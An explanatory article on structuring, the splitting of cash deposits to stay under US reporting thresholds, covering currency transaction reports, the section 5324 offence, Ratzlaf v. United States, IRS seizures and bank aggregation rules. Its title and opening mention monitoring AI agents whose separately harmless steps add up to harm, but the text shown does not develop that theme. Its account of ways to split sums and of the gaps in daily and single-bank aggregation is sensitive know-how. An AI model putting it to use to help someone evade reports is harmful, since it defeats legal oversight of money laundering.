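# Splitting transactions to avoid review, and detecting it by adding them up, in anti-money-laundering, audit and the monitoring of AI agents

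## Thresholds and the ways a sum is split to stay under them

Structuring means arranging transactions, usually by splitting a large one into several smaller ones, to avoid a report or check that the large one would trigger. In the best-known case, a US bank must report a cash deposit of $15,000 to the government but not one of $8,000, so a customer with $15,000 and something to hide has a reason to deposit it in parts. Accountants face a related problem when someone hides a large false figure in many small entries. So do people who supervise AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions with tools), because steps that each look harmless can cause harm together. The simplest check is single-item review, which means checking each transaction, entry or action by itself, and it can miss these cases. The usual remedy is aggregate review, which means checking a group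 of items together, by their total or their pattern.

### Why reviewers use thresholds

A threshold is the amount above which somebody must report or examine an item. Reviewers use thresholds because they have far more items than they have time to examine, and a large item usually matters more than a small one.

The US rule on reporting cash transactions goes back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires financial institutions to help the government detect money laundering, the practice of making criminal proceeds look legitimate. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, the audit arm of Congress, the Act required reports that would be highly useful to law enforcement and left the details, including the threshold, to the Treasury, which set it at $10,000 in a 1972 regulation. The Treasury has never adjusted the threshold for inflation. It would be about $72,880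 in 2023 dollars, so a rule that originally covered only very large sums of cash now also covers more ordinary ones, such as the price of a used car.

This threshold triggers a currency transaction report, or CTR. A bank, casino or other financial institution files one when a person's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a business day. The form gives the name, address and taxpayer number of the people involved. It doesn't imply suspicion; a grocery that deposits the takings from a good weekend will trigger one. An institution files a suspicious activity report, or SAR, when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect unlawful activity, including structuring. Congress authorised the SAR requirement in 1992, twenty years after the CTR. A clerk or a computer can decide whether a CTR is due by comparing the day's cash total with $10,000, but deciding whether to file a SAR requires judgement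 about what a transaction means.

The reporting threshold can change over time and vary by place and type of business. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds for banks, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). That same month, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act and collects the reports, kept a much lower threshold in force in parts of Texas and New Mexico. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes the order, which requires check cashers, currency exchangers and similar businesses in the listed areas to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027.

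Even with a $10,000 threshold, institutions filed 12.9 million CTRs in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023, by GAO's count. Of the roughly 167.5 million filed over the ten years to 2023, 107 million, or 64 percent, were for amounts between $10,000 and $20,000, and only 7 percent were for more than $72,880. Because small transactions far outnumber large ones, any cut in the threshold would add many more reports. FinCEN's estimates work out at about $3.40 per report, or some $71 million for a year like 2023, but several banks told GAO that the true cost was between $10 and $81 per report.

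Financial audits use a different kind of threshold, called materiality. The auditor, an accountant independent of the business, gathers evidence about its accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement. A misstatement is a difference, caused by error or fraud, between what the accounts show and what they should show. It is material if its size or kind could influence a reasonable user of the accounts, such as an investor or a lender. A $400 mistake in the stationery bill of a company with $50 million of profit would not change a lender's decision, but it might if the $400 turned out to be a bribe. Because auditors cannot check every line of a large ledger, they set a figure for materiality, look hardest at the largest items and test a sample of the rest.

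Size is a better reason for review in audit than in policing, because a large error distorts the accounts more than a small one, almost by definition. A large cash deposit is only somewhat more likely than a small one to interest an investigator, and it is no more criminal. The evidence for even that difference in interest is modest. Investigators using FinCEN's portal opened 8.5 percent of the CTRs for more than $72,880 and 5.0 percent of those between $10,000 and $20,000. Whether a report is opened is a poor measure of its value, since most investigators search by name and open whatever comes up, but the gap is small for a system that sorts by size alone.

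### The weakness of the rule

Write x for the size of an item and T for the threshold. The rule examines x if x > T and otherwise lets it pass. Now take a sum S, larger than T, and cut it into n pieces, none of them larger than T. The rule examines none of the pieces, and so all of S goes by unseen. Such a cut exists whenever n × T is at least S, which makes the smallest sufficient number of pieces

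n = S / T, rounded up to a whole number.

Splitting a sum of S = $95,000 to stay within a threshold of T = $10,000 takes at least n = 10 pieces, because S/T is 9.5 and nine pieces of at most $10,000 total at most $90,000. Ten equal pieces are $9,500 each. A review of every transaction above $10,000 would include a single $95,000 transaction but none of these ten pieces.

Changing T changes only the number of pieces needed. At the inflation-adjusted threshold of $72,880, the same $95,000 needs two pieces. Under the border order, it needs 96, because reporting begins at exactly $1,000 and each piece must be smaller than that. If each piece imposes a burden c on the splitter in effort, fees and risk, then moving S unseen imposes a total burden of roughly c × S / T, so halving the threshold roughly doubles the burden. A threshold on single items therefore makes splitting more burdensome but does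 not limit the total that can pass unseen.

The argument holds whatever counts as an item. Since 1987 the Treasury has required institutions to add together the cash transactions that they know to be by or for one person in one business day, so the x that a bank compares with $10,000 is a daily total. Ten deposits of $9,500 for one customer on one Tuesday would trigger a CTR, which they would not do under a rule for single deposits. But the formula applies unchanged to daily totals, and the same money deposited over ten business days makes ten totals of $9,500, each below the threshold. An aggregation rule like this one moves the weakness from the single transaction to whatever total the rule uses.

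### Five ways to divide a sum

The legal definition of structuring covers more than keeping a deposit just under $10,000. According to the regulation's wording in FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US banking regulators publish for their examiners, a person structures by conducting cash transactions "in any amount, at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days", alone or with others, to evade the CTR. This definition covers splitting money by amount, place, time and person. The appendix's examples add a fifth dimension, the instrument, meaning the form the money takes. Splitting along each dimension hides the total by removing a different piece of information, which a reviewer has to recover to see the total.

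In the simplest case, someone splits a sum by amount, making several smaller payments in place of one. To add them back together, a reviewer needs a record of the payments below the threshold and the account each went into. A bank has this record in its ledger, but FinCEN does not, because its database is a collection of reports and an ordinary $9,500 deposit that nobody finds suspicious does not generate one.

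Splitting by time spreads the payments over days or weeks. To detect it, the reviewer needs a record of past transactions and has to choose an aggregation window, the period over which to add them together. The window for a CTR is one business day. A longer window catches slower splitting but also includes more unrelated transactions, since almost any shop that takes cash will pass $10,000 over enough days.

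A sum split across several places is easier to detect when they all belong to one bank. The branches share a ledger, and the 1987 rules require the bank to add up transactions across them, including those at cash machines. When the sum is split across different banks, each sees only its own fraction of the money and may have no grounds for suspicion, so only someone who can collect records from all the banks can work out the total.

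Structuring can be divided among several people who each handle a small part, so that the payments carry different names. This is called smurfing, after the small and numerous comic-book Smurfs, though many people use "smurfing" and "structuring" interchangeably. The reviewer then does not know who is acting for whom. The CTR rules are meant to address this by distinguishing the conductor, who stands at the counter, from the beneficiary, on whose behalf the conductor acts. Some of the banks that GAO interviewed recorded the conductor of every cash transaction, one large bank began at $500, and three other large banks collected nothing about conductors below $10,000. A bank that does not record conductors below $10,000 may have the payments on file and still be unable to tell that the same person made several of them.

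A sum can also be split by instrument, which is the least obvious of the five ways. The appendix describes people who use cash to buy money orders, official bank checks or traveler's checks in amounts under $10,000, and sometimes under $3,000, the threshold at which the seller must keep a record of the purchase. A cash rule does not apply to these instruments when they reach a bank, because they are no longer cash. The reviewer needs to know where each one came from, and sometimes this can be worked out from the paper itself. FFIEC mentions instruments with sequential numbers, the same handwriting, or the same small stamp or initials.

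The list runs roughly from splits that one bank can reconstruct alone to those it cannot. A bank can use its own records to reconstruct a sum that a customer has split by amount or by time. If the sum has passed through several banks, people or types of monetary instrument, the bank needs facts that other institutions hold or that nobody recorded.

Whether a series of deposits counts as structuring depends on its purpose. A café owner who deposits each day's takings of $3,000 is not structuring. Someone who makes the same deposits to avoid a CTR is, and in the United States that is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. Bank staff do meet customers with legally obtained money who avoid these reports. Many of the bank and credit union representatives GAO interviewed said that some customers cancel or split a large cash transaction when they learn it requires a form, because they are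 uneasy about giving personal details.

### What splitting costs the splitter

In the formula, c represents the work, expense and risk that each piece adds for the splitter. Ten deposits take more handling than one. If he makes them all himself, his face and name keep appearing. If he uses helpers, he has to pay them and trust them with cash, and any of them could describe the scheme to the police. Each piece also leaves its own record of the time, place and amount, while a single deposit would have left one record and a CTR.

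Splitting a deposit to avoid a currency transaction report (CTR) is often a bad trade, because it risks a suspicious activity report (SAR), in which the bank reports the customer's behaviour as suspicious. Investigators would most likely never have opened the CTR. Of the CTRs filed in the ten years to 2023, law enforcement had opened only about 5.4 percent through FinCEN's portal by the end of the period, though that count leaves out searches on agencies' internal systems. Officials at many law enforcement agencies told GAO that the CTR requirement forces criminals into conduct that raises their chances of detection by other means. Institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring on SARs in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023.

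The officials who made this claim work for agencies that use CTRs and mostly want to keep the present threshold, so they are not neutral about its benefits. The 900,000 figure counts suspicions that banks recorded. It includes innocent customers and excludes every scheme that no bank noticed, so it cannot be used to work out what share of structuring succeeds. It does show that splitting leaves traces that banks detect in large numbers.

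The FFIEC says that any scheme to turn criminal cash into accounts or investments is likely to involve some form of structuring, unless the launderer smuggles the cash abroad or mixes it with the takings of a legitimate business.

### Unseen items and innocent-looking items

A small item can escape in two quite different ways. Either nobody looks at it, or somebody looks and it seems innocent.

Some transactions go unseen because they fall below a threshold, just as an auditor's sample can miss an entry. Transactions above a threshold can also go unseen, as most CTRs do, because a report can be filed without anyone reading it. The harder cases are those where someone sees the transactions but can't tell whether they were split to avoid a report. FFIEC gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on a Monday and another $9,900 on the Wednesday. A teller handled both deposits,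 and a compliance officer may have studied both. The guidance for examiners is that the bank should not assume structuring, but should look into the account's history and the customer's circumstances. The deposits alone do not settle the matter, since a restaurant might deposit exactly those sums after two ordinary days.

Suppose a sum is split into n pieces. Let p be the chance that a reviewer looks at a given piece, and q the chance that a reviewer who sees only that piece finds it suspicious. Each piece escapes with probability 1 − pq, and if the pieces are independent, all n escape with probability (1 − pq)ⁿ. If a reviewer looks at one piece in ten and always recognises a bad one, then p = 0.1 and q = 1, and ten pieces all get through about 35 percent of the time. If the reviewer looks at two in ten, that falls to about 11 percent.

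Suppose the reviewer looks at every piece but finds only one in ten suspicious, so that p = 1 and q = 0.1. The formula again gives a 35 percent chance that the whole sum escapes, but this is probably too low because it assumes ten independent verdicts. Ten deposits of $9,500 look alike, and a reviewer who judges each by itself and clears the first has the same reason to clear the other nine. If the verdicts always agree, the whole sum escapes nine times in ten, as often as a single piece would. Extra staff or a lower threshold would not change that, because the reviewer already looks at every deposit but doesn't consider them together.

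## The offence of splitting transactions to avoid a report

One response to splitting is to keep the reporting threshold and make the splitting itself a crime. A prosecutor can then treat ten deposits of $9,500 as a single act by showing that the customer made them to avoid a report. The United States has had such an offence since 1986. Before then, courts disagreed on whether splitting a deposit broke any law.

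### The gap before 1986

The Bank Secrecy Act allowed the Treasury to require reports from banks and from anyone else who took part in a cash transaction, but the Treasury chose to require them only from banks. A customer who deposited $7,500 on a Monday and another $7,500 on the Tuesday therefore had no report to file. The bank didn't have to file one either, because the cash deposited on each day did not exceed $10,000.

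Prosecutors fell back on two general criminal statutes. One forbids concealing a material fact from a federal agency by a trick or scheme. The other covers anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if that person or someone else did it directly.

This worked in *United States v. Tobon-Builes* (1983). According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the defendant used about $185,200 in cash to buy some 21 cashier's checks (checks that a bank draws on itself), each for less than $10,000, under a variety of names, some of them false. His main defence was that he had no legal duty to report his own cash transactions. But the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, upheld the conviction because he knew that banks had to report and had arranged his purchases to keep them from doing so.

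The First Circuit (1985), which covers most of New England, came to the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Anzalone*. The defendant had bought three checks from a Boston bank on one day in November 1980 and nine more by 1 December, to pay for bonds for the wife and mother of a public official. The twelve checks totaled about $100,000, and none was for more than $10,000. The court reversed his conviction because a criminal law must give fair warning of what it forbids, and neither the Act nor the regulations prohibited customers from splitting a transaction. The judges cited a 1981 report in which the government's auditor had told Congress the same thing about the law.

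A concurring judge in *Anzalone* was less sure about the first day, when the defendant had bought three $8,500 checks from three tellers at two branches. The instructions on the form for reporting cash transactions required banks to add together one person's transactions on one day if they knew of them, so the defendant might have been hiding a duty to report that the bank already had. He spread the later purchases over several days, which only kept a duty to report from arising.

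Other courts also rejected such prosecutions. A U.S. Department of Justice brief lists decisions from the Seventh, Eighth and Ninth Circuits as well as the First. Even the Eleventh Circuit did not accept every such prosecution. In *U.S. v. Denemark* (1986), the defendant had agreed to buy a house in Tampa for $155,000 and made 14 cash transactions at 14 different banks. The dissenting justices in *Ratzlaf* count this among the cases that rejected liability.

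### What section 5324 forbids

Congress closed the gap in October 1986 with section 5324 of title 31, which took effect the following January. A Senate committee wrote that the bill would adopt the rule in *Tobon-Builes* and undo *Anzalone* and *Denemark*.

The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids three acts when done for the purpose of evading a reporting requirement: causing a bank to omit a required report, causing it to file a report with a material omission or misstatement (for example by lying about whose cash it is), and structuring a transaction with one or more financial institutions. The section treats attempts like completed acts. It also covers people who assist in structuring, so a helper who carries some of the cash to the counter commits the offence too if he shares the purpose.

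A customer can violate the third prohibition even if no bank had to file a report. The regulatory definition covers splitting across banks and days, so the cash need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any single day, as FFIEC points out. Denemark's use of 14 banks would therefore not be a defence today. In *U.S. v. Paul* (1994), the Eleventh Circuit called whether a bank had to report "wholly irrelevant" to the customer's guilt.

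In the Senate report's example, someone with $18,000 buys two $9,000 cashier's checks at two banks, or on two days. This is structuring only if he does it specifically so that the banks will not report. Splitting $2,000 into four transactions of $500 is not structuring, because nobody would have had to report the $2,000. The offence therefore depends on a total, as an aggregation rule does, but it has no aggregation window. A bank needs a fixed period to add up thousands of customers' transactions every day, whereas a prosecutor can combine transactions from any period if he can prove that one purpose connects them.

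Congress later extended the section to other reports and records, including those on cash carried across the border and large cash payments to ordinary businesses. The section also covers orders for particular areas, so a person who keeps payments below $1,000 to avoid the 2026 order in Texas and New Mexico commits the same offence.

The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine. It rises to ten years, with double the fine, if the person also breaks another federal law or structures as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. The government can also take the money.

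### *Ratzlaf v. United States*

On 20 October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack at the High Sierra Casino in Reno, Nevada. The casino gave him a week to pay. He returned on the due date with $100,000 in cash and said he did not want any written report of the payment. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check for the whole debt without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks.

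The banks had the same duty to report. Ratzlaf and his wife went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for $9,500 each. At some banks they tried to buy two, one for each of them, and cancelled when the staff said this would require a report. Ratzlaf returned to the casino and paid off $76,000, the value of eight checks. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more checks.

Prosecutors charged Ratzlaf, his wife and the casino employee with structuring. Ratzlaf admitted splitting the transactions to keep the banks from reporting them, but argued that he had not known this was illegal. At the time, the penalty came from a separate provision, section 5322, which punished anyone "willfully violating" the reporting laws. The trial judge told the jury that the government did not have to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was a crime, and the jury convicted him.

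The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in January 1994 by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that "willfully" had to add something to the offence, because section 5324 already required a purpose of evading the report. In cases on the other reporting duties, appeals courts had read the same word to require a purpose to disobey the law, and the majority thought it should mean the same thing here. The government therefore had to prove that Ratzlaf knew his conduct was unlawful.

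The government had argued that nobody structures transactions innocently, so the purpose of evading a report was wrongful enough in itself. Ginsburg replied with the example of a small business owner who brings $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, because she thinks reports increase her risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that the reports would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The law often lets people stay under a limit on purpose. In 1873, the Court had said that a man could lawfully avoid a tax on checks of $20 or more by paying a $20 debt with two $10 checks.

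Justice Harry Blackmun, in dissent, thought that acting with the purpose of evading a report was enough to satisfy the statute's willfulness requirement. Ignorance of the law is ordinarily no defence, and someone who splits cash to avoid a report at least knows that the law regulates large cash transactions. Blackmun also explained the older cases well. The duty in those cases usually fell on the defendant himself, as it does on a bank. A bank that knows it must report also knows that it breaks the law by not reporting, so the older courts never had to decide which knowledge willfulness required. The question arises with a customer because he can know about the bank's duty without knowing that he has one of his own.

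He also rejected the comparison with tax. Congress expects people to plan around the many thresholds in tax law, he argued, but a person who evades a cash report defeats the purpose of the reporting rule, which is to give the government information. Nine other federal appeals courts had read the statute as he did.

Blackmun probably had the better account of what Congress meant in 1986, since the committee had said it wanted to adopt *Tobon-Builes*, where the court had not required knowledge that the conduct was illegal. But the majority's concern about notice was reasonable. Banks told Ratzlaf about the $10,000 rule, but nobody was required to tell him that section 5324 made structuring a crime. The Treasury had proposed in 1988 that banks tell their customers this, but it withdrew the proposal the next year.

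Before the ruling, agents had generally not collected evidence of whether suspects knew that structuring was illegal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, part of a manual for federal prosecutors. Prosecutors then lost many pending cases, and people whom juries had already convicted flooded the courts with petitions. Congress changed the law within nine months. From 23 September 1994, section 5324 had its own penalties and no longer depended on the word "willfully".

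### Proving purpose from lawful acts

The government must now prove that the defendant split transactions, knew that banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and intended to evade the report. It does not have to prove that the money came from a crime or that the defendant knew splitting was illegal.

Each deposit is lawful on its own, so the case usually depends on what the customer intended. Occasionally the customer reveals that intent. In *United States v. Scanio* (1990), the defendant made a payment at Citibank over two days, then told the teller that no report would be necessary because he had spread it out. An appeals court affirmed his conviction.

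More often investigators infer the purpose from the pattern. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined cases in which the IRS's criminal investigators seized money mainly because of structuring (*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, 2017). For 235 of these cases, TIGTA had the warrant application or a similar document that justified the seizure. Of these documents, 89 percent listed cash transactions of between $9,000 and $10,000, 86 percent listed transactions on consecutive days, and 64 percent listed several transactions on the same day. Forty percent also included evidence from bank employees, such as a teller who remembered a customer taking back some of his cash on learning that the total was over $10,000.

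A long run of deposits just under $10,000 is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is much weaker evidence of why the customer wanted to stay under that amount, and the offence depends on the reason. Some business owners told the IRS that their insurance limited how much cash they could handle. A shop with such a policy would produce the same pattern as one avoiding reports. The teller's story is better evidence of the reason, because the customer changed his behaviour when the report came up.

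However, in 29 percent of the files, the owner had also made transactions of more than $10,000, which suggests he did not always mind a report. In 37 percent, the bank had added up several transactions made on one day, as it must, and filed a report, generally without the customer knowing. Because the law punishes attempts, a customer can be guilty even if the government received the report he was trying to prevent.

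TIGTA also read the records of 229 interviews with the owners. In 141 of them, or 62 percent, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted deliberately keeping his own under $10,000. Those two facts do not quite establish the offence, because the shopkeeper with the insurance policy could truthfully say the same. Only 39 owners said they had wanted to keep their transactions from the government, though some of those who admitted nothing may have been lying.

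The IRS could seize the money before settling these doubts. A judge can issue a seizure warrant on probable cause, and the government can keep the money permanently if it shows in a civil forfeiture case that a violation is more likely than not. Only a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Agents interviewed the owner before the seizure and used his statements to justify it in only six of the 235 cases. The IRS said it often seized first so that owners could not move the money, but this meant the judge saw the pattern of deposits without hearing the owner's explanation.

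### Seizures of lawful money

The main objection to the offence is that it applies to people who have committed no other crime. The government collects cash reports to help find crime, and a report on a restaurant's lawful takings would not have helped. In *Ratzlaf*, the government did not claim that the cash came from crime.

To find out how often this happened, TIGTA drew a random sample of 306 of the 431 investigations in which the IRS had used civil forfeiture, mainly for structuring, in fiscal years 2012 to 2014. It excluded five that did not fit and 23 in which it could not determine the source of the money. The money came from a lawful source in 252 of the remaining 278 investigations (91 percent). Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. Investigators established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other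 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case.

The 91 percent figure covers only seizures in which structuring was the main charge against the money, and agents may often have pursued cases with evidence of drug dealing under other laws. The figure also depends on what investigators looked for. The auditors called money lawful when they found no evidence of an illegal source, and in the whole sample they found signs of a civil tax examination in only five cases, so some of the owners may have been hiding income that nobody checked. Still, the stated aim of the IRS programme was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and in most of these cases the IRS had no evidence of one.

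The courts also did little to separate innocent owners from guilty ones. Only one owner in the sample fought the forfeiture to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. In at least 37 cases the settlement included a promise not to prosecute, which gave owners a strong reason to give up some of their money even if they had a defence. Agents had advised owners of rights such as the right to silence in only five of the 229 interviews. The auditors thought that 54 owners had given reasonable explanations, such as the insurance limit, but only 11 of those owners' files showed that an agent had considered or checked the explanation.

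Richard Weber, the head of IRS Criminal Investigation, replied that the programme had never violated the law and that the Bank Secrecy Act makes no distinction between legal and illegal money (Accounting Today, *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*). He was right about the law, and the auditors had said the same. A practical argument close to Blackmun's in *Ratzlaf* also supports him. The government cannot tell which reports would have been useful until it has them, so an exception for honest customers would leave that judgement to the customers. This is a good reason to have some penalty for structuring, but a much weaker reason to take a shop's working capital when investigators have found no other offence.

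The IRS had already announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances and with a senior official's approval. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015. The number of investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, before the IRS policy changed, and then to 22 in 2015. From June 2016 the IRS sent about 1,861 letters inviting owners to ask for their money back, and it had received 454 petitions by the time of the audit.

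Congress wrote limits on these seizures into law in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. A pattern of deposits is no longer enough by itself for the IRS to seize property for structuring. The IRS also needs evidence that the money came from an illegal source or that somebody structured it to conceal another crime. It must notify the owners, normally within 30 days. An owner who then asks for a hearing in time gets the property back unless a court holds one within 30 days and finds probable cause.

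The 2019 Act restricts seizures by the IRS but does not change the crime. The Treasury regulation in eCFR's *Structured transactions*, current as of 13 August 2026, contains the same three prohibitions as the 1986 statute and no exception for lawful money. A shopkeeper who splits lawful takings to avoid a report is now fairly safe from an IRS seizure, but a prosecutor could still charge her with a crime that carries up to five years in prison.

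## Rules that require transactions to be added together

The structuring offence depends on the customer's purpose, which a bank can rarely be sure of, but banks must add cash transactions together whatever the purpose. If a bank knows of several cash transactions by or for one person on one business day, it must treat them as a single transaction and file a currency transaction report (CTR) if they total more than $10,000, even if the money is a restaurant's ordinary takings.

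The duty to add transactions together began as the instruction on the reporting form that troubled the concurring judge in *Anzalone*. The Treasury wrote it into a regulation in April 1987, a few months after structuring became a crime. The regulation is now 31 CFR 1010.313.

### How a bank works out the totals

The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Aggregation*, is short. Together with the Treasury's guidance, it amounts to a procedure that a bank repeats every business day:

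1. Collect the cash transactions from all of the bank's domestic branches.
2. Group them by the person who conducted them, and then again by the person they were for.
3. Within each group, add up the cash coming in and the cash going out separately.
4. Compare each total with $10,000.
5. File a CTR if a total is larger and the bank knows that the transactions in it belong to the same person.

The Treasury defined "business day" here as the day on which a bank routinely posts a transaction to the customer's account. Deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count on the next business day. If a café puts $4,000 in its bank's night deposit box on each of Friday, Saturday and Sunday, all three deposits count on Monday. The café's total is then $12,000, so the bank files a CTR.

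In step 2, grouping by beneficiary, the person a transaction is for, catches several people who pay into one account, as smurfs do, while grouping by conductor catches one person who pays into several accounts. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in his own account and, later that day, $6,000 in his employer's. Neither account has received more than $10,000, but he has deposited $11,000 in total, and the bank must report it if it knows he made both deposits.

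Because of step 3, a person can have four totals on one day: cash in and cash out as conductor, and cash in and cash out as beneficiary. A bank may not subtract one total from another, and it doesn't add deposits to withdrawals.

### A worked example

Suppose Anna owns an incorporated restaurant and Ben works for it. On Tuesday, Anna deposits $6,000 in the restaurant's account and Ben deposits another $5,000. Anna also deposits $3,500 in her personal account and withdraws $4,000 from it. The bank records who made each transaction.

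| Person and role | Cash in | Cash out | More than $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant, as beneficiary | $6,000 + $5,000 = $11,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Anna, as conductor | $6,000 + $3,500 = $9,500 | $4,000 | No |
| Anna, as beneficiary | $3,500 | $4,000 | No |
| Ben, as conductor | $5,000 | $0 | No |

The bank files a CTR because the restaurant's deposits total $11,000. FinCEN's (2019) guide for institutions that file the form includes a similar example, in which two people deposit money for a hotel. By the same method, the report would list $11,000 for the restaurant, $6,000 for Anna and $5,000 for Ben. It would leave out the $3,500 that Anna deposited for herself.

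The bank neither adds Anna's $4,000 withdrawal to her $9,500 of deposits nor subtracts it from them. Adding it would give a reportable total of $13,500, and subtracting it would give $5,500. Because the bank totals deposits and withdrawals separately, customers cannot reduce a reportable deposit by taking some cash out again, and ordinary customers do not trigger a report by depositing and withdrawing the same money.

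On Wednesday the restaurant deposits another $9,000. The bank starts a new count and has nothing to report, although the restaurant has now deposited $20,000 in two days.

The example assumes that Anna and her restaurant are separate persons. FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated businesses are separate persons, even when they have the same owner, but a bank can conclude otherwise from what it learns in the ordinary course of business. It might find that two companies have the same staff and address, or that a company's account repeatedly pays the owner's personal expenses. If the restaurant's account regularly paid Anna's rent, the bank could treat all of Tuesday's deposits as made for one person, which would bring the reportable total to $14,500. FinCEN says there is no universal rule for deciding this, so two careful banks could reach different totals from the same deposits.

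### What counts as knowledge

A bank has to add up only the transactions that it knows belong together. The Treasury's original draft covered transactions that a bank "is aware" of, and most comments on this proposal expressed concern. Banks wanted to know what awareness meant and whether they would have to buy computer systems to achieve it.

The Treasury's answers appear in FINRA's *Treasury Department Adopts Changes to the Requirements Concerning Financial Recordkeeping and Reporting* (1987), a notice to securities brokers, who have the same duty. The final rule replaced "is aware" with "has knowledge". Under the new wording, a bank has knowledge if a partner, director, officer or employee has it, or if an existing system that can add transactions together has it. A bank also has knowledge if it suspects structuring and asks no questions so that it can remain ignorant. Banks did not have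 to buy new systems, but the Treasury urged them to consider this ability when they next bought one.

This was a reasonable concession in 1987, when many banks could not easily compare the day's transactions across branches. But it gave banks with poor records a narrower duty, since a bank might not have to report two deposits at different branches if its computer failed to match them. A bank's duty therefore grows as its systems improve, even if the law stays the same. Three bank and credit union representatives told GAO that automation had increased the number of CTRs, particularly those that combine several transactions.

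A business can know about several transactions even when each of its clerks knows about only one. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003) answers a question about a money transmitter, a company that sends money for its customers. A customer gave $7,000 in cash to each of two of the company's agents on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. FinCEN replied that an institution includes its agents as well as its branches, so the company had to file a CTR for $14,000. The company had to file whether the money went to one recipient or two, because the customer had already handed over the cash.

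Casinos have their own version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* (2010). It uses a gaming day instead of a business day and specifies that a casino's knowledge includes what its employees learn by examining its books, logs and computer records. Adding up transactions can be slow because a gambler may use cash at several places in a casino without giving a name. Industry representatives told GAO that casinos sometimes use surveillance to match transactions to players who are not members. They also said that reviewing and adding up one day's reports usually takes 7 to 12 hours and can take two days in busy periods.

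### Missing names, days and banks

The conductor's identity is the information banks most often lack. A bank can tell from the account number whom a deposit is for, but the person at the counter may be an employee, a relative or a stranger. If Anna had deposited $4,500 for herself instead of $3,500, her total as conductor would have been $10,500. The bank would have had to report it only if it knew that Anna had also brought in the restaurant's $6,000.

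Banks disagree about how much they must do to find out which transactions to add together. The large bank that records who conducts each transaction of $500 or more told GAO that it does so to comply with the aggregation rules as it reads them, and that it often collects information it never needs. Another representative described recording every conductor as best practice. The three large banks that record nobody below $10,000 read the same rules and guidance differently. A teller who sees a stranger deposit $4,000 cannot know whether he will return that afternoon with $7,000, so a bank that waits for the total to pass $10,000 may have to work out afterwards who made the first deposit. FinCEN's *Guidance on the New Currency Transaction Report (CTR)* (1995), which is no longer in force, suggested checking the bank's records, telephoning customers and asking the tellers.

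FinCEN's current guide lets banks leave some names blank. If a restaurant receives four cash deposits of $3,000 in a day, at least one of them through a teller, and the bank has identified none of the people who made them, it can name only the restaurant in its report and tick a box for aggregated transactions. The government then learns that the restaurant received $12,000 but not who made the deposits.

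Two banks suggested to GAO that the rule should require adding up transactions only by beneficiary, and no longer by conductor. This would simplify the work, since the beneficiary is typically a customer whose details the bank already has, and it would protect the privacy of employees who deposit their employer's takings. But one person could then deposit $5,000 in each of six unrelated accounts on the same day without triggering a CTR. Only the total by conductor reveals this kind of splitting. Officials at the IRS's criminal investigation division also told GAO that a CTR may name the person who deposited money for a business when the bank's other records do not. The proposal therefore seems to lose too much information. Setting a clear amount above which every bank must record the conductor would remove most of the present confusion and keep the total by conductor.

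The one-day window is a simpler limitation, because a deposit on Tuesday isn't added to one on Wednesday. The duty to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) can cover transactions on different days. It generally applies once the suspicious transactions total $5,000, or $2,000 at a money services business such as a money transmitter. But it requires suspicion, so banks need a way to monitor activity over longer periods.

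The rule also doesn't combine transactions at different banks. If Ben had taken the restaurant's $5,000 to another bank, one bank would have counted $6,000 and the other $5,000, and neither would have filed a report. The Ratzlafs relied on this when they went from bank to bank.

### Reports that combine too much

Adding transactions together can also produce totals that mean very little. One large bank told GAO that it had encountered CTRs listing more than 750 people and businesses involved in the transactions. The bank splits such reports by region to fit in all the details. A large company with many branches and employees can generate a report like this on an ordinary day.

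Some federal agencies and more than half of the state and local agencies that GAO interviewed said large combined reports can be hard to review and are not necessarily useful. Officials at U.S. Customs and Border Protection and at a federal task force on organised crime said the reports may combine unrelated transactions, which makes it difficult to trace the money. If one report covers fifty employees and thirty shops, an investigator who finds a suspect's name in it still has to work out which cash the suspect handled.

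In fiscal year 2023, law enforcement opened 52.4 percent of the CTRs on file with more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3 percent of those with five or fewer. This appears to contradict the previous point, but GAO warns that the difference may only reflect how investigators search. Suppose each name on a report has a 1 percent chance of matching a search during the year, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of a report's k names matches is then 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is about 2 percent for two names and 45 percent for sixty.

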